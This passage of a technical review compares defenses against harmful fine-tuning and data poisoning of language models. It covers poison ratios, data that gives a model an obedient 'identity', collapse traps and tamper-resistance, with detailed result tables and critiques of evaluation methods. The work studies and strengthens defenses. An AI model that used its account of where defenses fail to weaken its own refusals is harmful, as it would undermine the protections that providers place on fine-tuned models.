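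The share of the accuracy gain that each defense keeps also depends on the baseline. Entesari and Fazlyab's own alignment step lowered this model's math accuracy from 28.0% to 17.0%. With the released model's 28.0% as the baseline, SafeGrad kept 89% of the gain and the chance-constrained method kept only 30%.

### Heavier poisoning

The next table gives accuracy for the same model and task at higher poison ratios, with the harmful score in brackets.

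| Model | 10% poison | 25% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.5% (51.0%) | 66.0% (60.5%) | 63.3% (63.7%) |
| SaLoRA | 66.7% (51.0%) | 66.8% (59.2%) | 65.5% (65.6%) |
| SafeGrad | 60.0% (41.8%) | 58.8% (46.1%) | 54.2% (49.5%) |
| Chance-constrained | 38.2% (38.9%) | 38.0% (40.4%) | 26.7% (36.0%) |
| Lisa | 37.2% (42.9%) | 31.3% (48.7%) | 29.0% (53.2%) |
| AsFT | 13.3% (36.6%) | 13.7% (36.9%) | 13.8% (34.8%) |
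| SafeLoRA | 13.7% (36.1%) | 13.0% (36.5%) | 13.5% (35.8%) |
| Vaccine | 46.5% (65.3%) | 46.5% (69.6%) | 37.8% (69.7%) |
| Booster | 45.0% (58.7%) | 45.2% (65.8%) | 42.7% (71.5%) |

The chance-constrained method compares better with SafeGrad under a strong attack. Its harmful score stayed between 36% and 41% at every poison ratio, while SafeGrad's rose to 49.5%. The gap grew from 2.9 points at 5% poison to 13.5 points at 50%. But the chance-constrained model's accuracy fell to 26.7%, or 21% of the gain, with a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. Training on only 500 math problems may explain some of this, though undefended training lost just three points from the same shortage.

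Vaccine and Booster did worse than undefended training on both harmfulness and accuracy at every poison ratio. At 50% poison, AsFT was on the frontier only because its harmful score was 0.2 points below the starting model's. That gap amounts to one or two prompts, so small differences along a frontier are weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test clean data. Their results therefore don't show what a customer with a harmless dataset would lose.

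### The same defenses on classification

On SST-2 and AG News, almost every defense appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. With Qwen 3.5 4B at a 5% poison ratio, undefended training reached 98.5% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 95.3% for AsFT and 95.7% for SafeLoRA. Both defenses kept the harmful score close to the starting model's 35%. On math, however, the same two defenses blocked all measurable learning, so a provider that tested only on SST-2 might conclude that full protection lowers accuracy by just three points or so.

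The table shows classification accuracy at 50% poison, with SST-2 first and AG News second in each cell.

| Model | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.0%, 89.0% | 98.0%, 85.5% | 83.0%, 85.0% |
| Undefended | 97.3%, 89.0% | 98.0%, 90.3% | 99.5%, 98.0% |
| SaLoRA | 97.5%, 89.8% | 98.3%, 92.5% | 99.7%, 98.5% |
| SafeGrad | 96.7%, 88.8% | 98.3%, 90.7% | 100.0%, 97.3% |
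| Chance-constrained | 95.7%, 92.7% | 95.7%, 90.2% | 98.5%, 92.8% |
| Lisa | 96.8%, 90.0% | 96.3%, 90.5% | 99.8%, 92.5% |
| AsFT | 95.2%, 90.7% | 97.2%, 89.2% | 98.2%, 89.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 95.2%, 89.8% | 96.7%, 88.5% | 87.8%, 91.0% |

In two of these six comparisons, undefended training gained nothing, so retained gain is undefined. On the Qwen models, none of the six defenses in the table lost more than 2.3 points of accuracy compared with undefended training. Losses were larger on Llama, which also had the most to gain from fine-tuning. SafeLoRA lost almost 12 points on SST-2, and AsFT lost almost nine on AG News.

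The scoring method may also have inflated accuracy on these two tasks. The program counted an answer as correct if the right label appeared anywhere in it, so an answer that mentioned all four news topics would pass. This could explain why the released Qwen 3.5 4B scored 100% on AG News but only 89% after alignment.

### Odd results on the larger models

Math results at 50% poison look quite different on the other two models. Each cell again gives accuracy, with the harmful score in brackets.

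| Model | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 38.0% (43.4%) | 18.5% (55.3%) |
| Starting model | 25.0% (54.6%) | 17.5% (78.6%) |
| Undefended | 30.0% (68.1%) | 35.5% (89.4%) |
| SaLoRA | 25.8% (71.0%) | 33.3% (89.5%) |
| SafeGrad | 31.7% (61.3%) | 35.8% (82.4%) |
| Chance-constrained | 32.5% (54.8%) | 26.8% (79.4%) |
| Lisa | 51.7% (62.2%) | 42.7% (84.8%) |
| AsFT | 23.5% (52.9%) | 20.5% (79.6%) |
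| SafeLoRA | 25.8% (50.1%) | 17.3% (77.8%) |
| Vaccine | 22.7% (68.7%) | 14.0% (84.3%) |
| Booster | 59.7% (61.9%) | 34.2% (90.8%) |

With Qwen 3.5 9B, undefended training ended below the released model and at less than half the accuracy of the smaller Qwen. Lisa scored 22 points higher than undefended training and Booster scored 30 points higher, far more than the variation between seeds. Retained gain for Lisa would be 534%, but only because the denominator is five points. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that their method also beat undefended training here, but its lead of 2.5 points is well within the noise. They don't explain the odd results. The program cut answers off after 256 tokens, so perhaps some of these models reasoned at length and never reached a final answer.

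Another problem is that the alignment step made both larger models more harmful than the released versions, Llama by 23 points. The safety data came from BeaverTails, which also made models less safe in the data-mixing experiments. Even a defense that perfectly preserved the starting Llama model's behavior would leave it giving harmful answers to almost four in five prompts.

Better alignment before fine-tuning changed the results more than many of the defenses did. *Antibody* (2026) presents a defense that covers both the provider's alignment and the customer's training. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their own method to models that had gone through the *Antibody* alignment, Llama's harmful score after math training was 54.3%, compared with 79.4% after ordinary alignment, and its accuracy was 30.0% rather than 26.8%. Qwen 3.5 9B also improved on both measures. The *Antibody* alignment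 ran for 20 passes and the ordinary one for three, so the longer training may explain some of the improvement.

### How firm the ranking is

With 200 test items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove this error if every run uses the same 200 items. *Antibody* used 1,000 GSM8K problems, which reduces the error to about 1.6 points. SafeGrad's 23-point lead over the chance-constrained method is too large for this kind of error to explain, but it could explain most of the differences on classification.

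The settings are a bigger worry because Entesari and Fazlyab took them from earlier papers where they could, even though those papers used different models, learning rates and adapters. They ran Lisa with a pull of 0.01, a hundredth of the default described earlier, and a pull that weak gave no protection in Huang and colleagues' tests. They set the strength of AsFT's penalty to 1, which did not hurt accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests but coincided with no learning on math here.

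Each defense was also tested at only one setting, though most have a parameter that trades safety against learning. A weaker AsFT penalty or a different SafeLoRA threshold might have given a result close to SafeGrad's. A fair comparison would vary these parameters on the same task and compare the resulting curves. Entesari and Fazlyab varied only their own method's settings, and only on SST-2, where accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.5%. It is unknown whether a looser constraint would let the model learn more math.

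They were also testing their own method against other people's, as is normal in the field. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) likewise compares a new defense with seven older ones on the same three tasks. But researchers usually understand their own method best and give it the most attention. In this case, their method didn't look especially good. In a further test on Qwen 3.5 4B, apparently a single run, the chance-constrained model scored only 14.0% on GSM8K, below the starting model.

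### Safety Anchor's comparison

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, compared five defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, using 10% poison and larger test sets. Their own defense, SBR, is a drift penalty that applies only to a few harmful prompts. Before training, the provider stores the final hidden state $h_{\theta_0}(x_k)$ that the starting model computes at the end of each prompt $x_k$. The loss then becomes

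$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x_k)\right\|^2,$$

with $K = 8$ prompts and $\lambda = 50$. The model computes its next-token scores directly from this hidden state, so it can't start complying with these prompts without changing it. Limiting the weights is less reliable, as Lu, Sha and colleagues showed by training a model on harmful data with a weight penalty. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73% while the distance from the starting weights stayed at about 0.9.

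In the table, DeepAlign is Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens of an answer. Each cell gives accuracy, with the harmful score in brackets. For AlpacaEval, accuracy is the share of wins against a reference model.

| Defense | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.6% (67.8%) | 91.0% (69.7%) | 82.8% (71.1%) | 43.9% (74.2%) |
| DeepAlign | 93.1% (25.9%) | 89.4% (30.1%) | 88.0% (20.7%) | 33.6% (23.7%) |
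| Lisa | 94.3% (52.5%) | 89.6% (58.7%) | 72.2% (40.4%) | 37.9% (58.2%) |
| Vaccine | 92.6% (61.4%) | 89.3% (61.5%) | 75.1% (64.3%) | 36.4% (62.9%) |
| Booster | 92.9% (59.8%) | 89.8% (63.7%) | 76.2% (71.5%) | 35.8% (54.3%) |
| SBR | 94.2% (5.8%) | 90.1% (5.1%) | 82.6% (5.6%) | 45.8% (6.2%) |

SBR matched or beat every other defense on both harmfulness and accuracy on AG News and AlpacaEval. On SST-2, Lisa was 0.1 points more accurate than SBR, but its harmful score was about nine times as high. On GSM8K, DeepAlign is also on the frontier, meaning no other defense beat it on both measures, because it was five points more accurate than undefended training. Accuracy losses on the classification tasks were again small for every defense, but Lisa lost almost 11 points on GSM8K. AlpacaEval had only 105 prompts, so DeepAlign's ten-point loss there amounts to about 11 prompts.

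Lu, Sha and colleagues don't report the starting model's accuracy. This matters most on GSM8K, where a recent Llama model can already solve most of the problems. DeepAlign may lead there because it preserved math skills that undefended training damaged.

They did sweep SBR's strength, but again only on SST-2. Accuracy fell from 94.6% with no penalty to 92.9% with the strongest one.

### GradShield's comparison

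Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, remove harmful examples from the customer's data instead of restricting the updates. The provider first trains on everything and tests the model's safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it unchanged, so a customer whose data causes no trouble loses no accuracy. If it fails, the provider scores each training example $x$ by how much learning from it would weaken refusals:

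$$\text{score}(x) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\cdot\nabla_\theta S(\theta_0).$$

Here $S$ is the starting model's raw output score for "I" minus that for "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful prompt. Aligned models usually begin refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". If the training algorithm doesn't rescale the gradient, a training step on $x$ lowers $S$ by roughly the learning rate times $x$'s score. GradShield drops the highest-scoring examples, retrains and tests again. It adjusts the cutoff if the model is still unsafe or has lost too much accuracy. If no cutoff works, the provider rejects the job.

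The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 1,000 task examples and 100 harmful ones. The baselines were SafeLoRA, the secret-prompt method and plain data mixing with 100 safety examples. Each table cell gives task performance, with attack success in brackets. Summaries are scored by word overlap. Attacks on the starting model succeeded 4% of the time.

| Task | Starting model | Undefended | Plain mixing | Secret prompt | SafeLoRA | GradShield |
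|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 34 | 53 (98%) | 52 (93%) | 53 (84%) | 52 (99%) | 53 (1%) |
| AG News | 75% | 92% (99%) | 92% (93%) | 88% (77%) | 90% (94%) | 91% (5%) |
| GSM8K | 86% | 83% (97%) | 83% (96%) | 84% (78%) | 81% (98%) | 87% (0%) |
| ARC, easy | 87% | 97% (96%) | 95% (94%) | 95% (61%) | 97% (96%) | 94% (4%) |
| ARC, hard | 74% | 81% (99%) | 82% (95%) | 80% (75%) | 82% (99%) | 79% (5%) |

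GradShield kept 94% of the accuracy gain on AG News and about 70% on the two ARC tests of school science questions. Those percentages are rough because each test had only 100 items. On the harder ARC test, one more correct answer would raise the retained gain by 14 percentage points.

On GSM8K, the model fine-tuned without a defense was worse than the starting model on both accuracy and harmfulness. It scored three points lower and complied with almost every harmful request.

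The ranking of defenses also depended on the harmful data. When the 100 harmful examples were designed to give the model a new, obedient identity, attack success, averaged over five seeds, was 75% without a defense and 8% with plain mixing. Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf filter, left attack success at 7% against openly harmful examples in the summary task, but at 53% against the identity examples.

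### Where the comparisons disagree

With SafeLoRA, models kept their accuracy but lost their safety in Hu and colleagues' tests, whereas in Entesari and Fazlyab's math tests on Qwen 3.5 4B they stayed safe but learned nothing. The threshold may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used SafeLoRA's default settings, which may have projected few matrices, while Entesari and Fazlyab's threshold of 0.5 seems to have removed most of the update. Neither result is good evidence of how SafeLoRA would perform with a well-chosen threshold.

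Lisa lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy by 10.6 points in *Safety Anchor* and raised it by 7.2 points in Entesari and Fazlyab's test. The two studies used different poison ratios and settings for Lisa, but they also seem to have measured different things. Entesari and Fazlyab found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 18.5% of the math problems before any training, while Hu and colleagues found 86% for the same model. The 256-token limit and the strict check of the final answer probably account for much of this gap. If so, much of what Qwen 3.5 4B learned about math in the frontier example was how to give a short answer in the expected form. A customer may well want that, but a defense that blocks learning the answer format may still let the model learn to reason.

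SBR's ranking changed even more when other researchers tested it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for malicious code. Attack success averaged 73% with SBR and 47% with Lisa, the reverse of their order in *Safety Anchor*. The learning rate was 20 times higher than in *Safety Anchor*, and the training data had no harmless examples. Tian and colleagues were promoting their own defense, SafeHold, which had the lowest attack success at 23%.

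In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built a library to run many defenses with the same training recipe and tests, because they consider results from separate papers hard to compare. They trained only on harmless data. Lisa and AsFT barely raised refusals above those of undefended training, although AsFT was among the safest methods in Entesari and Fazlyab's test. A method that combines SafeGrad and Vaccine, or shares code between them, did much better. On Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy beat that of undefended training by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on law questions. Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once and, for these two tasks, compared accuracy only with undefended training, so the defended model may simply have forgotten less.

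### Costs by type of task

Whether a defense is worth its drawbacks also depends on how much damage it prevents, which varies by task. In Seth and colleagues' tests, harmless math training lowered the average refusal rate on harmful prompts by at most six points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Code training had almost no effect on one model's rate but lowered another model's by 65 points. A customer with harmless math data may therefore be accepting a defense's drawbacks for protection it hardly needs.

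The evidence on code is the thinnest. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a coding dataset with 1% safety data and found changes of about one point. Tian and colleagues also tested coding, but they trained only on harmful requests and answers, so the scores measure how much skill the models kept, not how well they learned. Average accuracy was 42.0% before training, 38.2% without a defense, 36.8% with SBR, 34.8% with Lisa and 48.4% with SafeHold. The six-point gain with SafeHold is strange, since the training data was harmful text. Other results in the study are strange too. For example, the models trained without a defense refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though the training taught them only to comply.

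The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Changes are in percentage points compared with undefended training, unless the table says otherwise.

| Type of task | Typical change in accuracy | Largest losses | Main difficulty in reading the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Within 3 points for most defenses | SafeLoRA lost 12 on SST-2 with Llama 3.1 8B | Many starting models are already near the ceiling |
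| Math | Within 1 point for data mixing on most models; −9 to +6 for SafeGrad; −35 to +22 for Lisa | AsFT and SafeLoRA lost up to 53 on Qwen 3.5 4B | Starting scores for the same model range from 18.5% to 86% |
| Code | About 1 point either way for data mixing | The secret prompt lost 4 points of word overlap on SQL queries | HumanEval is small, and few defenses have results on a coding task that the model had to learn |
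| Summaries | −3.5 to +1.4 points of word overlap | SafeLoRA lost 3.5 on Gemma | Word overlap is a rough measure of quality |
| Open-ended instructions | −10 to +9 | DeepAlign lost 10 on Llama 3.1 8B | Some tests have only about 100 prompts |
| Familiar symbols with new meanings | No learning with a KL penalty of 0.1 | The KL penalty lost the whole gain, 30 to 38 points | One model, one penalty strength and single runs |

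## Defenses that look safe because the model has not learned

A low harmful score after fine-tuning can mean that a defense worked or that the training failed. For example, a provider could preserve every refusal by setting the learning rate to zero, but the customer would receive the starting model unchanged. In the shared math test on Qwen 3.5 4B, AsFT and SafeLoRA had almost the lowest harmful scores, but the models trained with them had not learned any measurable math.

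### Training less as the baseline

The simplest alternative to a defense is to train less, with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, which requires no safety data or new code. A defense is worth using only if it makes the model safer than one trained less, without the defense, to the same task accuracy.

Some defenses may do little more than imitate a shorter run. In the one-variable example from the section on drift penalties, the task loss is $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta-m)^2$ and the weight starts at 0. After $T$ steps of ordinary training with learning rate $\eta$, the weight is

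$$\theta_T = \left[1-(1-\eta h)^T\right]m.$$

With $\eta h = 0.01$, training moves the weight halfway to $m$ in 69 steps. A drift penalty with $\lambda = h$ also stops the weight halfway, so it produces the same model as stopping training after 69 steps. With many weights, the two methods differ in how far they move the model along different directions, and a plain drift penalty can beat a short run only because of those differences.

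A cruder baseline splits requests at random between the undefended model and the starting model, and needs no further training. In Entesari and Fazlyab's math test at 5% poison, sending 45% of requests to the undefended model would match the chance-constrained model's accuracy of 39.5%, with a harmful score of about 40.5%. The chance-constrained model's harmful score was 38.6%, or only about 13 fewer harmful answers in 700. SafeGrad beats the same kind of mix by 4.5 points, or about 31 answers. A shorter training run might do better than the mix, but Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test one.

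### Two learning rates on seven tasks

In their work on DataRx, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B without any defense on seven tasks at two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$. The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks. Attack success also rose more at the higher rate for all three models on most tasks.

The starting model also mattered. Before any fine-tuning, attacks using DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, succeeded 65.5% of the time against Mistral, 12.75% against Llama 3 and 9.5% against Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning made Mistral substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

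Zhang and colleagues point out that an honest customer who raises the learning rate to get a better model may unknowingly weaken its refusals. They suggest that earlier researchers underestimated this risk because they used low learning rates and models with firmer refusals.

The experiment also reveals a gap in their evidence for data mixing, because they trained the mixtures in their main comparison at the higher rate. Adding 1% Aegis data lowered Llama 3's average attack success from 20.24% to 7.50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the right comparison is with an undefended run at the lower rate. The lower accuracy at $2\times10^{-5}$ suggests that the safety data did have some benefit. However, they made only one pass through the data at each rate, and a few more passes at the lower rate might have closed the gap in accuracy.

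### Careful settings and weight averaging

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm blamed on fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on two harmless instruction collections, Dolly and Alpaca, and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. They compared the best settings with several defenses, including their own, which keeps a running average of the weights during training.

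The table gives chat quality on MT-Bench, from 1 to 10, and the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, measured by a keyword search.

| Training | Dolly, quality | Dolly, not refused | Alpaca, quality | Alpaca, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Best settings | 4.89 | 4.62% | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% | 5.38 | 3.08% |
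| Weight penalty | 3.81 | 14.42% | 4.13 | 18.46% |
| Safety data added | 4.30 | 4.81% | 4.97 | 9.81% |
| Gradient projection | 3.81 | 0.58% | 4.16 | 2.31% |

Better settings alone protected refusals about as well as adding safety data did, and far better than the weight penalty. A researcher who compared the safety data only with ordinary settings would have credited the data with a benefit that better settings also provide. Gradient projection, an older method related to SafeGrad's gradient surgery, preserved the most refusals but lowered chat quality on both datasets.

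Better settings lowered scores on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), from 80.5% to 74.8% for Llama 2 and from 88.6% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5 3B. Weight averaging left both scores within a point of ordinary training.

Why the averaging works is unclear. Kim and colleagues update the average at each step as

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

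where $\eta$ is now the weight on the old average. They say that this retains knowledge from the original model. But at $\eta = 0.25$, the starting weights make up about a millionth of the average after ten steps, and a pass through Dolly takes many more steps than that. Either the code does something different from the formula or the benefit has another source. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 brought unrefused requests down to zero but lowered chat quality to 3.29.

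A bigger problem is that MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions, which Llama 2 7B Chat could already do before it was trained on Dolly or Alpaca to do the same. In the SafeLoRA experiments, the same Llama 2 model scored 6.31 on MT-Bench before any fine-tuning. Every score in the table is lower, although the judges differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The model may well have been both safest and best at chat before fine-tuning, in which case MT-Bench can't detect a failure to learn.

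Kim and colleagues gave their gentler runs more passes through the data to check whether those runs had learned less. At the lower of two learning rates, the extra passes cut unrefused requests from 15.56% to 8.56%, while chat quality stayed level or improved. More training therefore does not always mean more harm, but this result doesn't establish that the model learned a new task.

### Whether the two results conflict

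The two studies trained and tested their models differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether gentle training hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues scored specific tasks after one pass over the training data, using LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues mostly updated all the weights, allowed extra passes, and scored general chat.

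Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) provide a better test in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, choosing software tools, and US bar exam questions, all of which left the model room to improve. They measured forgetting as the average drop across nine other abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks.

On chemistry, settings chosen for both learning and retention raised accuracy by 34.6 points and lowered scores on other abilities by 1.4. Choosing them for accuracy alone added 2.2 points of accuracy and 7.1 points of forgetting. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered accuracy by about one point but preserved nine points on other abilities.

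On the bar exam, by contrast, the best settings gained 23.3 points, but the model's other abilities fell by an average of 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a drop of at most three points, the gain was only 7.3. Gentle training can therefore lose almost none of the gain on one task and most of it on another. Refusals are only part of the average for other abilities, but most of the forgetting occurred on tests where the model writes its own answers, which include both safety tests.

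Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches, which combine more examples into each update, while Joshi and colleagues did best with small batches at a low learning rate. For a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches mean fewer updates, so part of the safety benefit that Kim and colleagues found may come from training less.

Other researchers have had less success with low learning rates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues repeated its worst case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, and found settings with which the model learned more than in the original run and forgot almost nothing. The original search may have missed these settings.

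A lower learning rate can worsen performance on both the new task and an existing skill. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3 14B for one pass over worked reasoning examples. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the model scored 44.3% on competition math, and its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At $10^{-5}$, it scored only 28.7% on math, and its instruction-following score fell to 40.5%. Perhaps the run at the lower rate ended while the model was still learning a new style of answer.

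Chen and colleagues open their theoretical paper by saying that gaining capability through fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety". Given the chemistry and tool results, "inevitably" is too strong, at least for forgetting in general. But a provider can't count on finding settings that avoid serious forgetting for every task, and may not be able to recognize them from the training run alone. Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in training loss or in distance from the starting weights between the runs that forgot badly and those that didn't.

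### No movement, lost ability and nonsense

A model can fail to learn the customer's task in several ways, and they look different once someone measures more than the harmful score.

| What happened to the model | Customer's task | General tests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hardly moved | Like the starting model | Like the starting model | Refuses as before |
| It lost general ability | Often poor | Below the starting model | Refuses, or gives weak answers |
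| It writes nonsense | Near zero | At or below chance | Neither refuses nor helps |
| It learned and stayed safe | Near undefended training | Near the starting model | Refuses coherently |

The model trained on swapped operators with a KL penalty is a clear case of one that barely learned its task. The best examples of lost abilities and nonsensical output come from models that developers hardened before release. These defenses are applied earlier than the fine-tuning defenses compared so far, and most of them address attackers who can download the weights.

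*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of the five used TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during the developer's training so that the safeguards survive it later. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The other four scored at least 40%, and the original model scored about 45%.

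Part of this loss came from the answer format. The TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the chosen option instead. When a language model graded the answers by content, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss remained.

TAR made the model somewhat harder to misuse. Under the worst attack, its harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the original model's on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scale also gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model can score as safer without refusing more. The score alone can't show how much of the drop came from added safety rather than lost ability.

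A defense can also damage a model without making it safe. Hossain and colleagues hardened models themselves with other published methods. Two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered MMLU-Pro on the Llama models from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, yet attacks brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. The CTRL model repeated the word "assistant" or recited lists of options. Ordinary training on the same data broke the model in the same way, so the cause was probably the data or settings rather than the method. The T-Vaccine paper tested models only after further fine-tuning, and the method may never have been meant to produce models that work well before it.

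A broken model can also look dangerous. Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack that made Qwen3 8B most harmful, without limiting how much accuracy the model could lose. The attack they found lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The attacked model complied with harmful requests but would probably have been little use to a criminal. In their main results, they therefore count only attacks that lower the MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value. A similar limit would make sense for defenses.

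### Collapse as the goal

Some defenses block learning on purpose. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, which leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes the model nearly impossible to train. It multiplies the strongest directions in a few weight matrices by a large number and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The loss then curves far more sharply around the current weights, so a normal training step overshoots.

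In the one-variable example, each step multiplies the remaining distance to $m$ by $1-\eta h$. With $h = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is 0.9, and the weight approaches $m$ steadily. If the curvature becomes 10,000 times larger, the factor is −999, and a single step leaves the weight 999 times as far from $m$ as it was before.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B needed 293 steps of harmful training to pass a 60% score on the harmful task. With a multiplier of one million, every run collapsed within ten steps and ended near 4%. Rosati and colleagues count this collapse as a successful defense. They identify it by a doubling of perplexity, which may mean that the model produces nonsense or only that it predicts text much less well.

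Rosati and colleagues note that small multipliers can backfire by speeding up training. With a weaker multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average with a score of 67%, although at least one had also collapsed. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a skilled attacker can undo the method by making the model larger.

SpecDef changes scores on general benchmarks by at most about one point before fine-tuning, so the model passes any test of stability. It fails on trainability because SpecDef slows all training, including harmless training. A company that publishes weights might accept this, but it would make a commercial fine-tuning service useless.

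*CTRAP* (2025) describes a more selective trap. The developer trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning makes it collapse into repeating the word "error", while ordinary fine-tuning is not meant to trigger the collapse. The paper reports that the method protected Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B strongly and preserved their performance on harmless tasks. The hard case for a customer is a mostly harmless dataset with some harmful examples, because a collapse would also destroy what the model learned from the harmless ones.

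### When blocked learning is acceptable

If nearly all of an upload is harmful, a model that learns nothing from it is a good result, because no honest customer loses anything when that training fails. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples that teach complete obedience raised the share of requests it did not refuse to 45.77% with ordinary settings, while the best settings kept it at zero.

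A provider that knows an upload is harmful can reject it, which takes less compute than training a model that won't learn from it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about LoRA adapters, arguing that mixed data is the case that matters because the provider can discard an adapter trained only on harmful data. The provider seldom knows the mixture in advance, and a filter doesn't fully solve this.

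Suppose 1% of 10,000 uploads are mostly harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. The filter flags 90 harmful uploads and 198 honest ones. If the provider blocks learning on every flagged upload, more than two-thirds of the affected customers have done nothing wrong.

Some defenses can preserve a model's refusals when little of the uploaded data is harmful, while still letting the model learn. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and trained the rest on data that was 5% harmful. The model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before training. Its average loss on held-out task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, so it had learned something. When 15% of the data was harmful, the model refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests.

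### A checklist for reading a defense's results

1. Compare the defended model with the starting model on the customer's task, on general tests and on harmful requests. If all three results match, the defense may only have stopped the training. If the general tests are much worse, the low harmful score may come from lost ability.

2. Use a task that the starting model can't yet do and that undefended training teaches well. *Representation Noising* (2024) tests a hardened Llama 2 this way, on structured writing tasks where models start with very low scores and improve greatly. It also helps to check whether the low starting score reflects a missing skill or only an unfamiliar answer format.

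3. Match accuracy before comparing harm. Run undefended training at several learning rates and lengths, find the run that reaches the defended model's accuracy, and compare the harmful scores of those two models. If no undefended run matches, compare the whole curves. The defense and the baseline should get equal effort in choosing their settings.

4. Check that the answers are coherent, and count refusals directly. Lee and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's verdicts on 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the two disagreed on more than a tenth of them. In 92% of those disagreements, Llama Guard rated an answer safe although it contained no recognizable refusal. Such answers need reading, because they may be nonsense, one-letter replies like those from the multiple-choice models, or sensible warnings. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as coherent only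 if the original model gives it a perplexity below 50. Perplexity can miss a model that repeats one word, since repetition is easy to predict, so a separate test for repeated phrases is useful as well.

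## Added training compute and preparation

A defense can protect a model and let it learn, yet still be too slow or laborious to run for every customer. The extra work can come at each training step, in preparation before training, or in repeated runs to find good settings.

### Counting forward passes

A forward pass runs a batch of examples through the model to compute its predictions. For a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$, the main computation is the product $Wx$. The backward pass needs two more products of about the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for $W$. A step of full fine-tuning therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. LoRA freezes $W$ and skips its gradient, and the gradients for the thin added matrices take little computation, so a LoRA step takes about as much as two forward passes.

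On this basis, the table gives the estimated work per step in forward passes. The estimates assume that safety examples are as long as the customer's and that a separate safety batch is as large as the customer's.

| Defense | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2 | 3 | – |
| Data mixing, 5% extra examples | 2.1 | 3.15 | 5% |
| KL penalty on the customer's data | 3 | 4 | 33–50% |
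| Separate safety batch at each step | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| Separate safety batch with a KL loss | 5 | 7 | 133–150% |
| Projection after training | 2 | 3 | almost none |

The 5% that data mixing adds comes from running more steps, since each step takes about as long as before. Lisa also adds little work to each step, but its default settings spend some steps on safety data, and making up for those takes 11% more steps. A provider that uses a separate safety batch can reduce the compute it adds by shrinking it. A batch a quarter of the size adds only about 25%.

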